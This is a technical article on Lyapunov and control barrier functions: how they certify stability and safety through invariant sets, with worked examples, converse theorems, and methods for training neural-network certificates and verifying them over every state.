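# Lyapunov and control barrier functions: the invariance requirement and its weaker alternatives

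## What Lyapunov and barrier functions certify

A Lyapunov function is a function of a dynamical system's state that proves the system settles at a resting point. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of the state that proves a controller can keep the system out of unsafe states. Both belong to control theory, the study of steering machines and processes by feedback. Aleksandr Lyapunov published his method in 1892. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the barrier idea to conditions for invariant sets that Nagumo gave in the 1940s, and presents the form now generally used.

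Lyapunov and barrier functions are certificates. If a Lyapunov function satisfies its inequalities on a stated set of states, the system is stable there, and if a barrier function does, the system is safe there. One can check these inequalities state by state and draw conclusions about entire trajectories without solving the equations of motion, but the inequalities must hold at every state in the set. When the controller is a neural network, such a function is hard to find and hard to check, so several groups have looked for weaker conditions that still prove something useful.

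### States, policies and trajectories

The state x is a list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines what the system does next. For a car on a straight road, it could be position and speed. The controller chooses the input u from a set U of allowed values, which is usually bounded because brakes and motors have limits. The model is a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), in continuous time and an update rule, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), in discrete time.

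A policy π, or feedback controller, assigns an input u = π(x) to each state x. Substituting the policy into the model gives the closed loop, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)). The theory assumes that the closed-loop dynamics are locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any given state, the difference in dx/dt between two states is at most a constant times the distance between them. Exactly one trajectory then starts at each state x, and φ(t, x) denotes the state it reaches at time t. An equilibrium is a state where dx/dt = 0. Without loss of generality, the formulas below use coordinates in which the equilibrium is the origin.

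Lyapunov and barrier functions certify the behavior of a model of the system. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from it.

### Stability and the Lyapunov conditions

An equilibrium at the origin is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay as close as one likes. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x| ≤ δ implies |φ(t, x)| ≤ ε for all t ≥ 0. Stability does not require trajectories to converge to the equilibrium. For example, a frictionless pendulum hanging at rest is at a stable equilibrium, even though a light push sets it swinging forever.

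Asymptotic stability on a set S requires that the equilibrium be stable and that φ(t, x) → 0 as t → ∞ for every x in S. Neither condition implies the other. For example, a trajectory might converge to the equilibrium only after a long excursion, however near it started. Exponential stability also bounds the rate of convergence by requiring constants C ≥ 1 and λ > 0 such that |φ(t, x)| ≤ C·e^(−λt)·|x| for every x in S and all t ≥ 0. The constant C allows the trajectory to move away at first. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada, 2026) uses these definitions as the starting point for one of the weaker conditions. The equilibrium's region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which trajectories converge to it.

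For a closed loop in continuous time, a continuously differentiable function V is a Lyapunov function if

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state;
- dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0 at every state except the origin.

The second line uses the chain rule to give the rate at which V changes as the state moves, which can be computed from the state alone. In *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy, since a system that keeps losing energy must eventually come to rest.

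In discrete time, the decrease condition requires V to fall from one state to the next, V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) < 0, and V need only be continuous. For example, the one-dimensional system x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k doubles its state at every step without control. The policy u = −1.5x changes it to x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k, so V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step.

Small changes in the inequality change the conclusion. If dV/dt is only known to be at most zero, V proves stability but not convergence. The pendulum's energy is an example, since it stays constant. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) notes that proving convergence from this weaker inequality typically takes an additional LaSalle-type argument. The equilibrium is exponentially stable if there are positive constants k1, k2 and k3 such that k1·|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ k2·|x|²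 and dV/dt ≤ −k3·|x|².

A Lyapunov function's guarantee depends on the set where its inequalities hold. Dawson and colleagues state the classical theorem with the whole state space as the region of attraction, which is correct only if trajectories cannot leave that space and V grows enough towards its edges. Certificates for learned controllers usually cover a bounded region, such as a box around the equilibrium. The decrease condition stops trajectories from leaving a sublevel set {x : V(x) ≤ c} that lies wholly inside the box, so trajectories that start in such a set converge. The certificate alone does not prove convergence from the corners of the box.

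### A two-state example

The following closed loop is small enough to work by hand:

dx1/dt = −x1 + 4·x2, dx2/dt = −x2.

One can read it as a system in which the controller sets the rate of change of x2 directly, dx2/dt = u, under the policy u = −x2. Its trajectories have a closed form. From the starting state (a, b), x2(t) = b·e^(−t) and x1(t) = (a + 4bt)·e^(−t), so every trajectory ends at the origin. The proposed Lyapunov function is

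V(x) = 0.5·x1² + 2·x1·x2 + 4.5·x2².

Completing the square gives V(x) = 0.5·(x1 + 2·x2)² + 2.5·x2², which is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. For the decrease, the partial derivatives of V are x1 + 2·x2 and 2·x1 + 9·x2, and so

dV/dt = (x1 + 2·x2)(−x1 + 4·x2) + (2·x1 + 9·x2)(−x2) = −x1² + (4 − 2 − 2)·x1·x2 + (8 − 9)·x2² = −(x1² + x2²).

The cross terms cancel and the result is negative away from the origin. V is a Lyapunov function on the whole plane.

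The trajectory that starts at (0, 1) reaches about (1.47, 0.37) at t = 1. Its distance from the origin grows from 1 to about 1.52, while V falls from 4.5 to about 2.77. Distance from the origin is therefore not a Lyapunov function for this system. V works because its level sets are tilted ellipses whose shape fits the way the system moves.

The same V also proves exponential stability, with k1 ≈ 0.264, k2 ≈ 4.736 and k3 = 1. These constants give the bound |φ(t, x)| ≤ 4.24·e^(−0.106t)·|x|, which is valid but quite loose, since the exact solution decays nearly as fast as e^(−t).

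### Safe now and safe for ever

Convergence and safety are separate properties. The closed loop in the two-state example is exponentially stable, but it can still violate a safety constraint such as x1 ≤ 3. From the state (2, 2), which satisfies the constraint, x1(t) = (2 + 8t)·e^(−t) rises to about 3.78 at t = 0.75 before the trajectory converges to the origin.

The constraint set, which holds the states that violate no constraint at this moment, differs from the set of states from which the system can still avoid a future violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but braking at 8 m/s², it would need about 125 metres to stop. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations*, a paper from this year on robot navigation, calls such states inevitable collision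 states and notes that they are typical of the field.

A controller that checks constraints only one step or a few steps ahead can still reach a state from which a violation is unavoidable. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a simulated emergency-braking task. The controller plans five steps ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again. With no condition on where each plan must end, the vehicle drives on until the five-step plan reaches the constraint. It then brakes as hard as it can, but by then it cannot avoid a violation.

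Guaranteeing safety for all time requires a set that trajectories do not leave. A set S is invariant for a closed loop if x in S implies φ(t, x) in S for all t ≥ 0. It is control invariant if, for every x in S, some allowed choice of inputs over time keeps the trajectory in S forever. Control invariance depends only on the system and its input limits, whereas invariance also depends on the policy. The largest control invariant subset of the constraint set, which *Safe Value Functions* (2021) and Hobbs and colleagues call the viability kernel, contains exactly the states from which safety for all time is possible. A bad policy can still cause a crash from a state in the viability kernel, because the definition requires only that some choice of inputs would avoid it.

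### The barrier condition

A control barrier function describes a control invariant set by an inequality. Let h be a continuously differentiable function of the state, and take the superlevel set {x : h(x) ≥ 0} as the candidate safe set. In the definition that Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions*, take over from the standard literature, h is a CBF if at each state some allowed input u gives

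dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −κ(h(x)),

where κ is continuous and strictly increasing with κ(0) = 0. Any Lipschitz continuous policy that always picks such an input makes the set {h ≥ 0} invariant. (Ames and colleagues add a technical requirement, that the gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary h = 0.) If the set contains no unsafe state, every trajectory that starts in it is safe.

The function κ sets how fast the system may approach the boundary. h may fall quickly where it is large, far inside the boundary, but may not fall at all at h = 0. With the common choice κ(h) = a·h for a constant a > 0, the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−at), so h never drops below zero if h(0) ≥ 0. Kong, He and colleagues proved this for systems without inputs in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013), and compared their condition with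 an older one, dh/dt ≥ 0 in the present notation. The older condition never lets h decrease, which rules out much harmless behaviour.

For the car, let d be the distance to the wall, v ≥ 0 the speed towards it, and u the acceleration, limited to the range from −8 to 8 m/s². The candidate h = d fails because its derivative is −v whatever the driver does, which is negative at d = 0 for any forward speed. The candidate h = d − v²/16 subtracts the stopping distance. Its derivative is −v·(1 + u/8), which full braking brings to zero, so a suitable input exists wherever h ≥ 0. With κ(h) = h, a car at 20 m/s and 50 metres from the wall has h = 25 and may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 30 metres it must brake at 6 m/s² or harder, and at 25 metres it must brake at the full 8 m/s².

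This candidate fails outside the set, where h < 0 and the condition requires h to increase. Braking cannot increase h once the stopping distance exceeds the distance left. A function that meets the condition on a larger region also draws trajectories back towards the safe set after noise or a modelling error has pushed them out. Ames and colleagues stress this practical benefit.

A Lyapunov function yields a barrier function for each of its sublevel sets. In the two-state example, one such function is h(x) = 2.5 − V(x). The ellipse V = 2.5 just touches the line x1 = 3, and dh/dt = x1² + x2², which satisfies the inequality on the whole plane with κ(h) = 0.2·h. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ 2.5 therefore keeps x1 at or below 3. The certified set correctly excludes (2, 2), where V = 28. It also excludes (0, 1), where V = 4.5, although x1 never exceeds 1.47 from there, so being outside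 the set does not show that a state is unsafe.

Sign conventions for h differ between papers. Dawson and colleagues and Kushwaha and Biron make h negative on the safe set, which reverses the inequalities. In the convention used here, the discrete-time condition is h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − η)·h(x_k), with η between 0 and 1. A CBF proves that a safe input exists, but not that a given policy will choose one. That requires either a separate proof about the policy or a safety filter, which corrects the policy's input when it is not safe.

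### Why learned policies need a certificate

A policy trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error towards a high total reward, comes without any of these proofs because the training does not require them. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the closed-loop guarantees of the variant that uses no model of the system as "none intrinsic". Even an optimal policy may leave the system unstable. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) gives a known example with the system x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k and the cost x² + u² at each step, where a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets the weight of later costs. The optimal policy stabilises the system only if that factor exceeds 1/3; at 0.2 the state grows by about 38 per cent per step. Adding a safety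 cost to the training usually bounds only the expected total cost, which Kushwaha and Biron observe does not by itself keep each trajectory inside a safe set. Users want to put such policies into aircraft, vehicles and medical devices, where Hobbs and colleagues count verification and certification among the largest barriers to autonomous control. Commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at a probability of 10⁻⁹, roughly one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so testing a single vehicle cannot demonstrate that figure. A certificate covers every starting state in its set at once, provided that the model is right and the inequality holds at all of them.

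## Why the standard conditions make level sets invariant

An inequality that holds at individual states can constrain whole trajectories because it makes certain sets invariant. If V decreases along trajectories, no trajectory can cross a level set of V outwards. Similarly, the barrier condition prevents trajectories from leaving the safe set through the level set h = 0. The proofs show at which states each inequality must hold.

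### A decreasing function traps trajectories

Suppose that dV/dt ≤ 0 on an open set D, and let Ω = {x : V(x) ≤ c} be a sublevel set that lies inside D and is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Then Ω is invariant:

1. Suppose that a trajectory starts in Ω and later leaves it. Let t* be the last time up to which it has stayed in Ω without a break. Because Ω is closed, the state at t* still belongs to Ω, so V ≤ c there.
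2. That state lies in D, and D is open, so the trajectory stays in D for at least a short time after t*.
3. During that time V cannot increase. V therefore stays at or below c and the trajectory is still in Ω, which contradicts the choice of t*.

Because Ω is compact, the trajectory also cannot escape to infinity in finite time, so it exists for all t ≥ 0. If Ω touched the boundary of D, step 2 would fail, so a certificate on a box does not cover the box's corners.

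The proof also works for every smaller c, so V has nested invariant sets that shrink to the origin, and stability follows. In the two-state example, V lies between 0.264·|x|² and 4.736·|x|². The set V ≤ 0.264 therefore fits inside the unit disc and contains every state within 0.236 of the origin. Trajectories that start within 0.236 of the origin stay within 1 of it.

Convergence also needs the strict inequality. V falls along the trajectory but cannot drop below zero, so it approaches a limit. If the limit were positive, the trajectory would stay forever in a compact set that excludes the origin. On such a set dV/dt is below some negative constant, so V would eventually become negative, which is impossible.

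### The barrier condition and Nagumo's theorem

Safety requires only one invariant set. A Lyapunov function makes every smaller sublevel set invariant too, so Ames and colleagues consider it too restrictive as a barrier. The CBF condition makes only the set h ≥ 0 invariant.

Suppose a policy ensures dh/dt ≥ −κ(h) on an open set that contains S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}. If a trajectory left S, h would be negative at some time t1 shortly afterwards, and there would be a last time t0 before t1 at which h was zero. Between t0 and t1, h would be negative, so −κ(h) would be positive and h would rise. But h cannot rise from zero to a negative value, so no trajectory leaves S.

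This argument uses the inequality at states just outside S. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) shows that a set may not be invariant if the inequality holds only on the set itself. The system dx/dt = −1 moves left and leaves the set x ≥ 0. Yet with h = x³ and κ(h) = 3·h^(2/3), dh/dt = −3x² satisfies the inequality at every x ≥ 0. The derivative of h is zero at the boundary even though the state is moving out. A linear κ(h) = a·h would have ruled out this h, since the inequality then fails for every x between 0 and 3/a.

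Nagumo's theorem explains why Ames and colleagues require a gradient that does not vanish on the boundary. Under the theorem, a closed set is invariant for a system with unique trajectories if and only if the velocity at each boundary state points into the set or along its edge, the geometric description given in *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020). If S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0} and the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary, this condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. Interior states need no condition because a continuous trajectory must pass through the boundary to leave. The short proof does not cover the car's function h = d − v²/16, which violates the barrier inequality outside the safe set. Nagumo's theorem still applies because the derivative of h with respect to d is 1 everywhere, so the gradient never vanishes.

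A CBF requires more than Nagumo's condition for practical reasons. A controller that enforces dh/dt ≥ 0 only at h = 0 is unrestricted until the state reaches that boundary, which has no thickness. Konda and colleagues point out that this can make the input discontinuous and sensitive to model and sensor errors. The car could accelerate freely until its stopping distance equalled the distance left, and would then have to brake fully at once. If the distance sensor read a metre too high, the car would hit the wall. The function κ also restricts dh/dt in the interior, so braking starts earlier.

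The standard condition also makes states outside S return to it, which invariance does not require. Under dx/dt = x, the set x ≥ 0 is invariant, but a state slightly to the left of zero moves further left, so no strictly increasing κ with κ(0) = 0 makes h = x satisfy the barrier inequality on the whole line. Konda and colleagues replace κ with a function μ that need not be increasing. They compare h with the solutions of dw/dt = −μ(w) that start at zero, and prove that S is invariant whenever the lowest of those solutions stays non-negative. With μ(w) = −w, their result shows that the set x ≥ 0 is invariant in the example, even though states outside it do not return.

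Inside a compact invariant set where the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary, the CBF condition is no stricter than invariance, as long as κ can be chosen freely. Let m(r) be the lowest value of dh/dt over all states with 0 ≤ h ≤ r. It is finite because the set is compact, and m(0) ≥ 0 by Nagumo's theorem, so some suitable κ lies above −m. A designer who fixes κ in advance may reject a set that is invariant.

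In discrete time the invariance proof takes one line, since h(x_k) ≥ 0 implies h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − η)·h(x_k) ≥ 0. The interior needs checking as well as the boundary, because a discrete-time state can jump from deep inside a set to the outside without touching the boundary.

### Level sets have to fit the motion

One of the two requirements the proofs impose on a certificate is geometric. Every sublevel set must be invariant, so the shape of the level sets depends on the vector field, which gives the velocity at each state. Siegelmann and colleagues attribute the difficulty of finding Lyapunov functions to this requirement.

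In the two-state example, the trajectory from (0, 1) first moves away from the origin. The derivative of the squared distance, N(x) = x1² + x2², shows where this happens:

dN/dt = 2·x1·(−x1 + 4·x2) + 2·x2·(−x2) = −2·x1² + 8·x1·x2 − 2·x2².

At (1, 1) this is −2 + 8 − 2 = +4. The derivative has the same sign along the whole ray from the origin through (1, 1), and at (0.707, 0.707), on the edge of the unit disc, it is +2. The trajectory from there moves out to a distance of 1.38 from the origin before it turns back, so the unit disc is not invariant, although the system is exponentially stable. The same scaling shows that no other disc around the origin is invariant either. The distance grows in every direction between 15 and 75 degrees and in the opposite sector, a third of all directions in total.

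For x1² + p·x2², the derivative is negative away from the origin exactly when p > 4, so any axis-aligned ellipse more than twice as wide as it is high does work. A designer can find this shape by algebra, but has no such formula for a neural network policy in ten dimensions, where a shape that works in one part of the state space may fail in another.

### Every state counts

The inequality must also hold at every state in the stated set, including states the data does not cover. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) name these unseen states as the main obstacle to deterministic guarantees from data.

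A violation in a very small region can invalidate the conclusion. For example, a one-dimensional closed loop on the interval from −1 to 1 might move towards zero everywhere except between 0.500 and 0.501, where a kink in the learned policy pushes the state to the right. V = x² decreases at every nonzero state outside that patch, but every trajectory that starts above 0.501 comes to rest at 0.501 instead of zero. The patch covers 0.05 per cent of the interval, so a thousand test states drawn uniformly at random would miss it about 61 per cent of the time.

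The effect of a violation depends on where it occurs. In this example only convergence is lost. The whole interval is still invariant because the velocity points inwards at both ends, and sublevel sets inside |x| < 0.5 keep their full guarantee. For a barrier function in continuous time, a violation well inside the safe set leaves Nagumo's condition intact, but one on the boundary can let trajectories leave the set. Someone who finds a flaw in a certificate may therefore be able to keep part of the claim, but only after locating all the violations. Much of the work on learned certificates develops methods for finding violations or proving that there are none.

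### Why a close approximation is not enough

Shen, Bichuch and Mallada (2022) point out in *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* that invariant sets must be specified very carefully. A subset of an invariant set need not be invariant. For the two-state system, the unit disc is not invariant even though it lies inside the invariant ellipse V ≤ 4.8.

A set can closely approximate an invariant set without being invariant itself. Suppose the upper edge of the invariant ellipse V ≤ 2.5, which is 6 units wide, is replaced between x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.8 with a straight line, removing a sliver less than 0.007 thick. At the left end of the line, the state (0, 0.745), the trajectory has slope −0.250 and the line has slope −0.256. The trajectory therefore passes above the line into the removed sliver, so the trimmed set is not invariant. The velocity crosses the original ellipse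 at an angle of only 1.5 degrees at this point, so an error slightly larger than that in the direction of the edge can let trajectories out, no matter how close the two edges are.

This matters for learned sets because the common networks with rectified linear units compute functions made of flat pieces. Their level sets have straight edges, or flat faces in higher dimensions. Training such a network to match a valid certificate's values does not ensure that its slopes match, and the sign of dV/dt or dh/dt depends on the slopes.

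*Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) proves that a strict form of invariance, in which the velocity points strictly inwards at the boundary, tolerates small disturbances added to the dynamics. On a compact set, a strict inequality has enough margin that it still holds under small simultaneous errors in h and its gradient. But the margin has to exist at every boundary state, and a designer who requires a larger one has fewer sets to choose from.

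### How much invariance is unavoidable

Despite these difficulties, all-time safety logically requires an invariant set. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour (2022), in *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions*, note that a system is safe from a given set of starting states if and only if some invariant set contains those states and excludes the unsafe ones. If such a set exists, trajectories from the starting states never leave it, so they never reach an unsafe state. Conversely, if the system is safe, the set of all states that these trajectories ever visit contains no unsafe state. That set is invariant because any trajectory from a visited state continues one from a starting state.

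A similar argument works when a controller chooses the inputs. If some input signal keeps the system safe forever when it starts at x, then the rest of that signal keeps it safe when it starts at any state it visits later. The viability kernel, the set of all starting states from which a controller can keep the system safe forever, is therefore control invariant. The region of attraction is also invariant, because a trajectory that starts at any later state on a converging trajectory also converges.

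A weaker certificate can thus make it unnecessary to compute an invariant set, but one must still exist. For example, no trajectory of the two-state system that starts in the unit disc gets further than 1.57 from the origin, so the disc is a valid set of starting states under the constraint |x| ≤ 1.6. The set of all points these trajectories visit is invariant and contains the disc, but there is no need to describe it if another method bounds how far the trajectories get from the origin. The invariant ellipse V ≤ 4.736 also contains the disc, but it extends to a distance of 4.24 from the origin, so it would not prove that the constraint holds.

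### Converse theorems

If the standard conditions are so hard to meet, it is natural to ask whether a suitable function exists at all. Theorems that derive a certificate from stability or safety are called converse theorems, and for stability the answer is favourable. According to Zubov's theorem, which Shen and colleagues use, a set A with the equilibrium in its interior is the region of attraction if and only if there are continuous functions V and g, zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, such that V approaches 1 at the edge of A and

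dV/dt = −g(x)·(1 − V(x))·√(1 + |f(x)|²),

where f(x) is the closed-loop velocity. (The theorem also includes some technical bounds on V and g.) For dx/dt = −x + x³, the region of attraction is the interval from −1 to 1, and V = x² works, since dV/dt = −2x²·(1 − x²). All sublevel sets V ≤ c with c < 1 are invariant, and together they fill the region of attraction. Invariance by itself therefore does not force a certificate to miss part of that region.

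Finding V this way requires solving a partial differential equation that contains the model, which Shen and colleagues call impractical when no model is available. For an exponentially stable system, one can also define V(x) as the integral of |φ(t, x)|² over all t ≥ 0. As the state moves along its trajectory, the integral loses its earliest part, so dV/dt = −|x|². In the two-state example, this formula gives the V used above; for instance, V(0, 1) is the integral of (16t² + 1)·e^(−2t), which is 4.5. But this construction is circular, because evaluating the integral requires every trajectory over infinite time, and a Lyapunov function is meant to avoid solving for trajectories.

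On compact sets with a nonzero gradient on the boundary, any function that describes a safe set is a CBF on it. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) shows that this can fail on unbounded sets. Its example is the system dx/dt = x·y + 1, dy/dt = −y + u. At x = 0, dx/dt = 1 whatever the input, so the set x ≥ 0 is safe. But h = x is not a CBF, because at any fixed x > 0 a sufficiently negative y makes h fall arbitrarily fast. The function h = x·e^y describes the same set and is a CBF, because its derivative with u = 0 is e^y, which is always positive.

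Mestres and Cortés also prove that a CBF exists under several more general conditions. One of their constructions takes a policy already known to be safe and assigns to each state the lowest value h will ever reach from there. This value cannot fall along a trajectory, because the future from a later state is part of the future from an earlier one. The resulting function may have kinks, so the proof smooths it, assuming that each trajectory from the interior keeps some positive margin from the boundary. Like the integral for stability, this construction depends on infinite trajectories, and it also requires the safe policy in advance.

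Safety alone does not guarantee a smooth barrier certificate. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour prove that one exists if the system is robustly safe, meaning that it stays safe under a sufficiently small disturbance to the dynamics, whose size may vary with the state. They also require the dynamics to be continuous and the closures of the starting and unsafe sets to be disjoint. The system dx/dt = x on x ≥ 0 is safe but not robustly safe, because any push to the left at the origin moves the state below zero.

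Requiring both convergence and safety can make a certificate impossible. A control Lyapunov function is one that some input can always make decrease. It is strictly compatible with a CBF if, at every state except the equilibrium, a single input strictly satisfies both inequalities. Mestres and Cortés show that no strictly compatible pair exists when the unsafe set includes a bounded obstacle surrounded by safe states. This is because following the trajectories would shrink the region of attraction continuously to a point, which is topologically impossible for a region with a hole. When a strictly compatible pair does exist, *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (2025) proves under mild assumptions that one function can certify both properties.

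None of these theorems guarantees that a certificate exists within the family a designer searches, such as polynomials of degree four or networks with two hidden layers. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (Dai, Gan and colleagues, 2013) notes that a failed search for a polynomial certificate therefore does not show that the system is unsafe.

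## Training a standard certificate and checking it at every state

Designers can rarely write a certificate for a neural-network policy by hand, so they usually fit a function to sampled states, search for states where it fails, retrain, and finally prove the inequalities over the whole region. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) describes an early version of this loop. A learner proposes a polynomial V, and a verifier looks for a state where V fails. A computationally intensive planning controller then supplies a suitable input at that state, and the learner discards every candidate that would not decrease there under that input. Current work mostly uses neural networks for V and often trains the policy together with it.

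### Fitting a candidate

The certificate's function class limits which proof methods will work. Sum-of-squares methods need polynomials. Networks with rectified linear units (ReLU) are affine on each of many flat-sided regions, so their gradient is constant within each one. Networks with smooth activations such as tanh have a gradient everywhere, but it varies with the state.

Some of the conditions can hold by construction. Long and colleagues use V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |r(x) − r(0)| + b·|x|², where J is the policy's learned value function, r is a trained network and b is a small positive constant. This V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use a formula for the policy that keeps the input within its limits and makes it exactly the holding input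 at the equilibrium. They report that two earlier continuous-time methods did not set this input correctly, so the origin was not an equilibrium of the closed loop and the convergence guarantee was unsound.

The remaining inequalities go into a loss function. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, minimise

V(0)² + (1/N)·Σ φ(−V(x_i)) + (1.5/N)·Σ φ(∇V(x_i)·f(x_i))

over N sampled states x_i, where f is the closed-loop velocity. With φ(z) = max(0, z), a sample adds nothing when its inequalities hold. Yarbrough and colleagues use a smooth version of φ that also puts a small penalty on states that barely pass. For a barrier function, the corresponding terms penalise negative h on the required starting states, non-negative h on unsafe states, and dh/dt below −κ(h). If the policy is trainable too, f depends on its weights, and each optimisation step adjusts both the policy and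 the certificate.

A loss of zero proves nothing about the states between the samples. Take the closed loop dx/dt = −x on the interval from −1 to 1, with a sample at every multiple of 0.1, and the candidate

V(x) = x² + 0.1·sin²(10πx).

The sine term and its derivative vanish at every sample, so V and its slope match those of x², and the loss with φ(z) = max(0, z) is zero. But at x = 0.575 the slope of V is about −1.99, so dV/dt ≈ +1.15. The decrease condition fails on roughly 40 per cent of the interval.

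Adding random samples helps in one or two dimensions, but helps less as the dimension grows. The cartpole, a cart balancing a pole, has four state variables. The region of attraction that Li and colleagues eventually found for it filled less than 1 per cent of the training box, so nearly all uniform samples would fall outside the region. They instead use gradient steps to choose some samples inside the current estimate of the region and others outside it, and they enlarge the box whenever converging trajectories leave it.

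### Counterexample-guided training

After a first round of training, the designer searches for states that violate the inequalities, adds them to the data and retrains. A search that takes little compute starts from many random states and follows the gradient of the violation uphill. Li and colleagues tested each training stage alone and both together. On the cartpole, candidates from the first stage alone passed every test by simulated trajectories, but all failed both the gradient search and the formal proof. Counterexample training without the first stage failed all three tests. With both stages, every run ended in a formal proof.

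The last violations can be very hard to find. Yarbrough and colleagues tested a nearly valid candidate for a two-link robot arm, with one violating region left among those they checked. The widely used network verifier α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds to find a violation, while their own tool, which examines the regions of the ReLU network one by one, took 13. Their tool also returns a counterexample from every violating region, which gives the next round of training more examples to learn from. For an early candidate on another system, it returned 221 in 12 seconds. A gradient search that finds no violation is only evidence that none exists, so the loop has to end with a method that covers every state.

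### Sum-of-squares programming

A polynomial that is a sum of squares of polynomials cannot be negative. To look for such a decomposition, one writes the polynomial as m(x)ᵀ·W·m(x), where m(x) lists the monomials up to half its degree and W is a symmetric matrix. If some such W has no negative eigenvalue, the polynomial is a sum of squares. For V in the two-state example, m(x) = (x1, x2) and W has the rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 4.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.264 and 4.736, the constants k1 and k2 from the exponential bound. Finding such a W is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with reliable solvers. To prove an inequality only on a region {x : p(x) ≥ 0}, one subtracts p times an unknown sum-of-squares multiplier and looks for a decomposition of what remains.

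Checking a given certificate this way is much easier than finding one. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) uses a barrier condition in which the unknown barrier multiplies another unknown polynomial. This makes the search non-convex, and problems of this type are NP-hard. Once the barrier is fixed, the problem becomes convex. Ren and Zhao have a fine-tuned language model propose barriers and run the convex test on each. A bad proposal wastes time, but it cannot pass the test unless the solver makes a numerical error.

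The method requires polynomial dynamics, so a policy with tanh units needs a polynomial approximation with a proven error bound. The matrix also grows quickly. For a polynomial of degree 8 it has 15 rows in two dimensions, 210 in six and 1,820 in twelve. Failure is inconclusive, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, and some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole space. Yarbrough and colleagues use a known example,

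dx1/dt = −x1 + x1·x2, dx2/dt = −x2.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan cite a theorem that every exponentially stable system has a polynomial Lyapunov function on bounded regions, but the theorem gives no limit on the polynomial's degree.

Yarbrough and colleagues trained a small ReLU network for this system on the box from −10 to 10 in each variable, and their whole loop took 8.3 seconds. They describe the system as certified throughout the box, but a decreasing function doesn't prove that, because trajectories can leave the box. At (10, 10), dx1/dt = 90, so the trajectory leaves immediately, and x1 climbs to about 8,100 before it returns. The system does converge from there, but the values of V on the box cannot prove it.

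### Satisfiability solvers and interval bounds

Many studies of neural certificates use the solver dReal, which can handle sines and exponentials. To prove that V > 0 and dV/dt < 0 throughout a region, the user gives dReal the negated claim that some state in the region has V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. The solver divides the region into boxes, bounds V and dV/dt over each box, discards boxes that cannot contain such a state, and splits the rest. If no box remains, the original claim is proved. Otherwise dReal returns a small box where the negated claim holds up to a numerical tolerance, which might not contain a real counterexample.

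The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which loses track of how the parts of an expression depend on each other. In the two-state example,

dV/dt = (x1 + 2·x2)(−x1 + 4·x2) + (2·x1 + 9·x2)(−x2).

Over the box where both variables lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the first product lies between 6.75 and 11.55 and the second between −13.31 and −8.91. Adding the upper ends gives the bound dV/dt ≤ 2.64, although the true maximum is −1.62. Splitting the box into four is not enough to prove that dV/dt is negative, but with sixteen boxes the worst upper bound is −0.645 and the proof succeeds.

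Halving every side of a d-dimensional box produces 2^d smaller boxes, so this repeated splitting takes much more computation as d grows. Li and colleagues timed dReal on six systems with two state variables. It took between 114 and 39,265 seconds (almost eleven hours) and returned no answer for the cartpole.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use linear bounds instead of constant ones. For each neuron, the verifier computes the range of possible inputs and encloses the activation function between two straight lines over that range. Combining these lines layer by layer gives a linear function of the state that lies above the quantity of interest throughout the box and whose maximum over the box is easy to compute. Linear bounds keep some of the dependence between terms that interval bounds lose.

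These bounds may still be too loose. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the standard remedy, branch and bound. The verifier splits the problem into parts, either by dividing the region or by fixing a given ReLU neuron as on or off, and bounds each part separately. It stops when every part passes or one part yields a counterexample. Graphics processors can bound thousands of parts in parallel. Li and colleagues used this method to check the same six systems in three to four seconds each.

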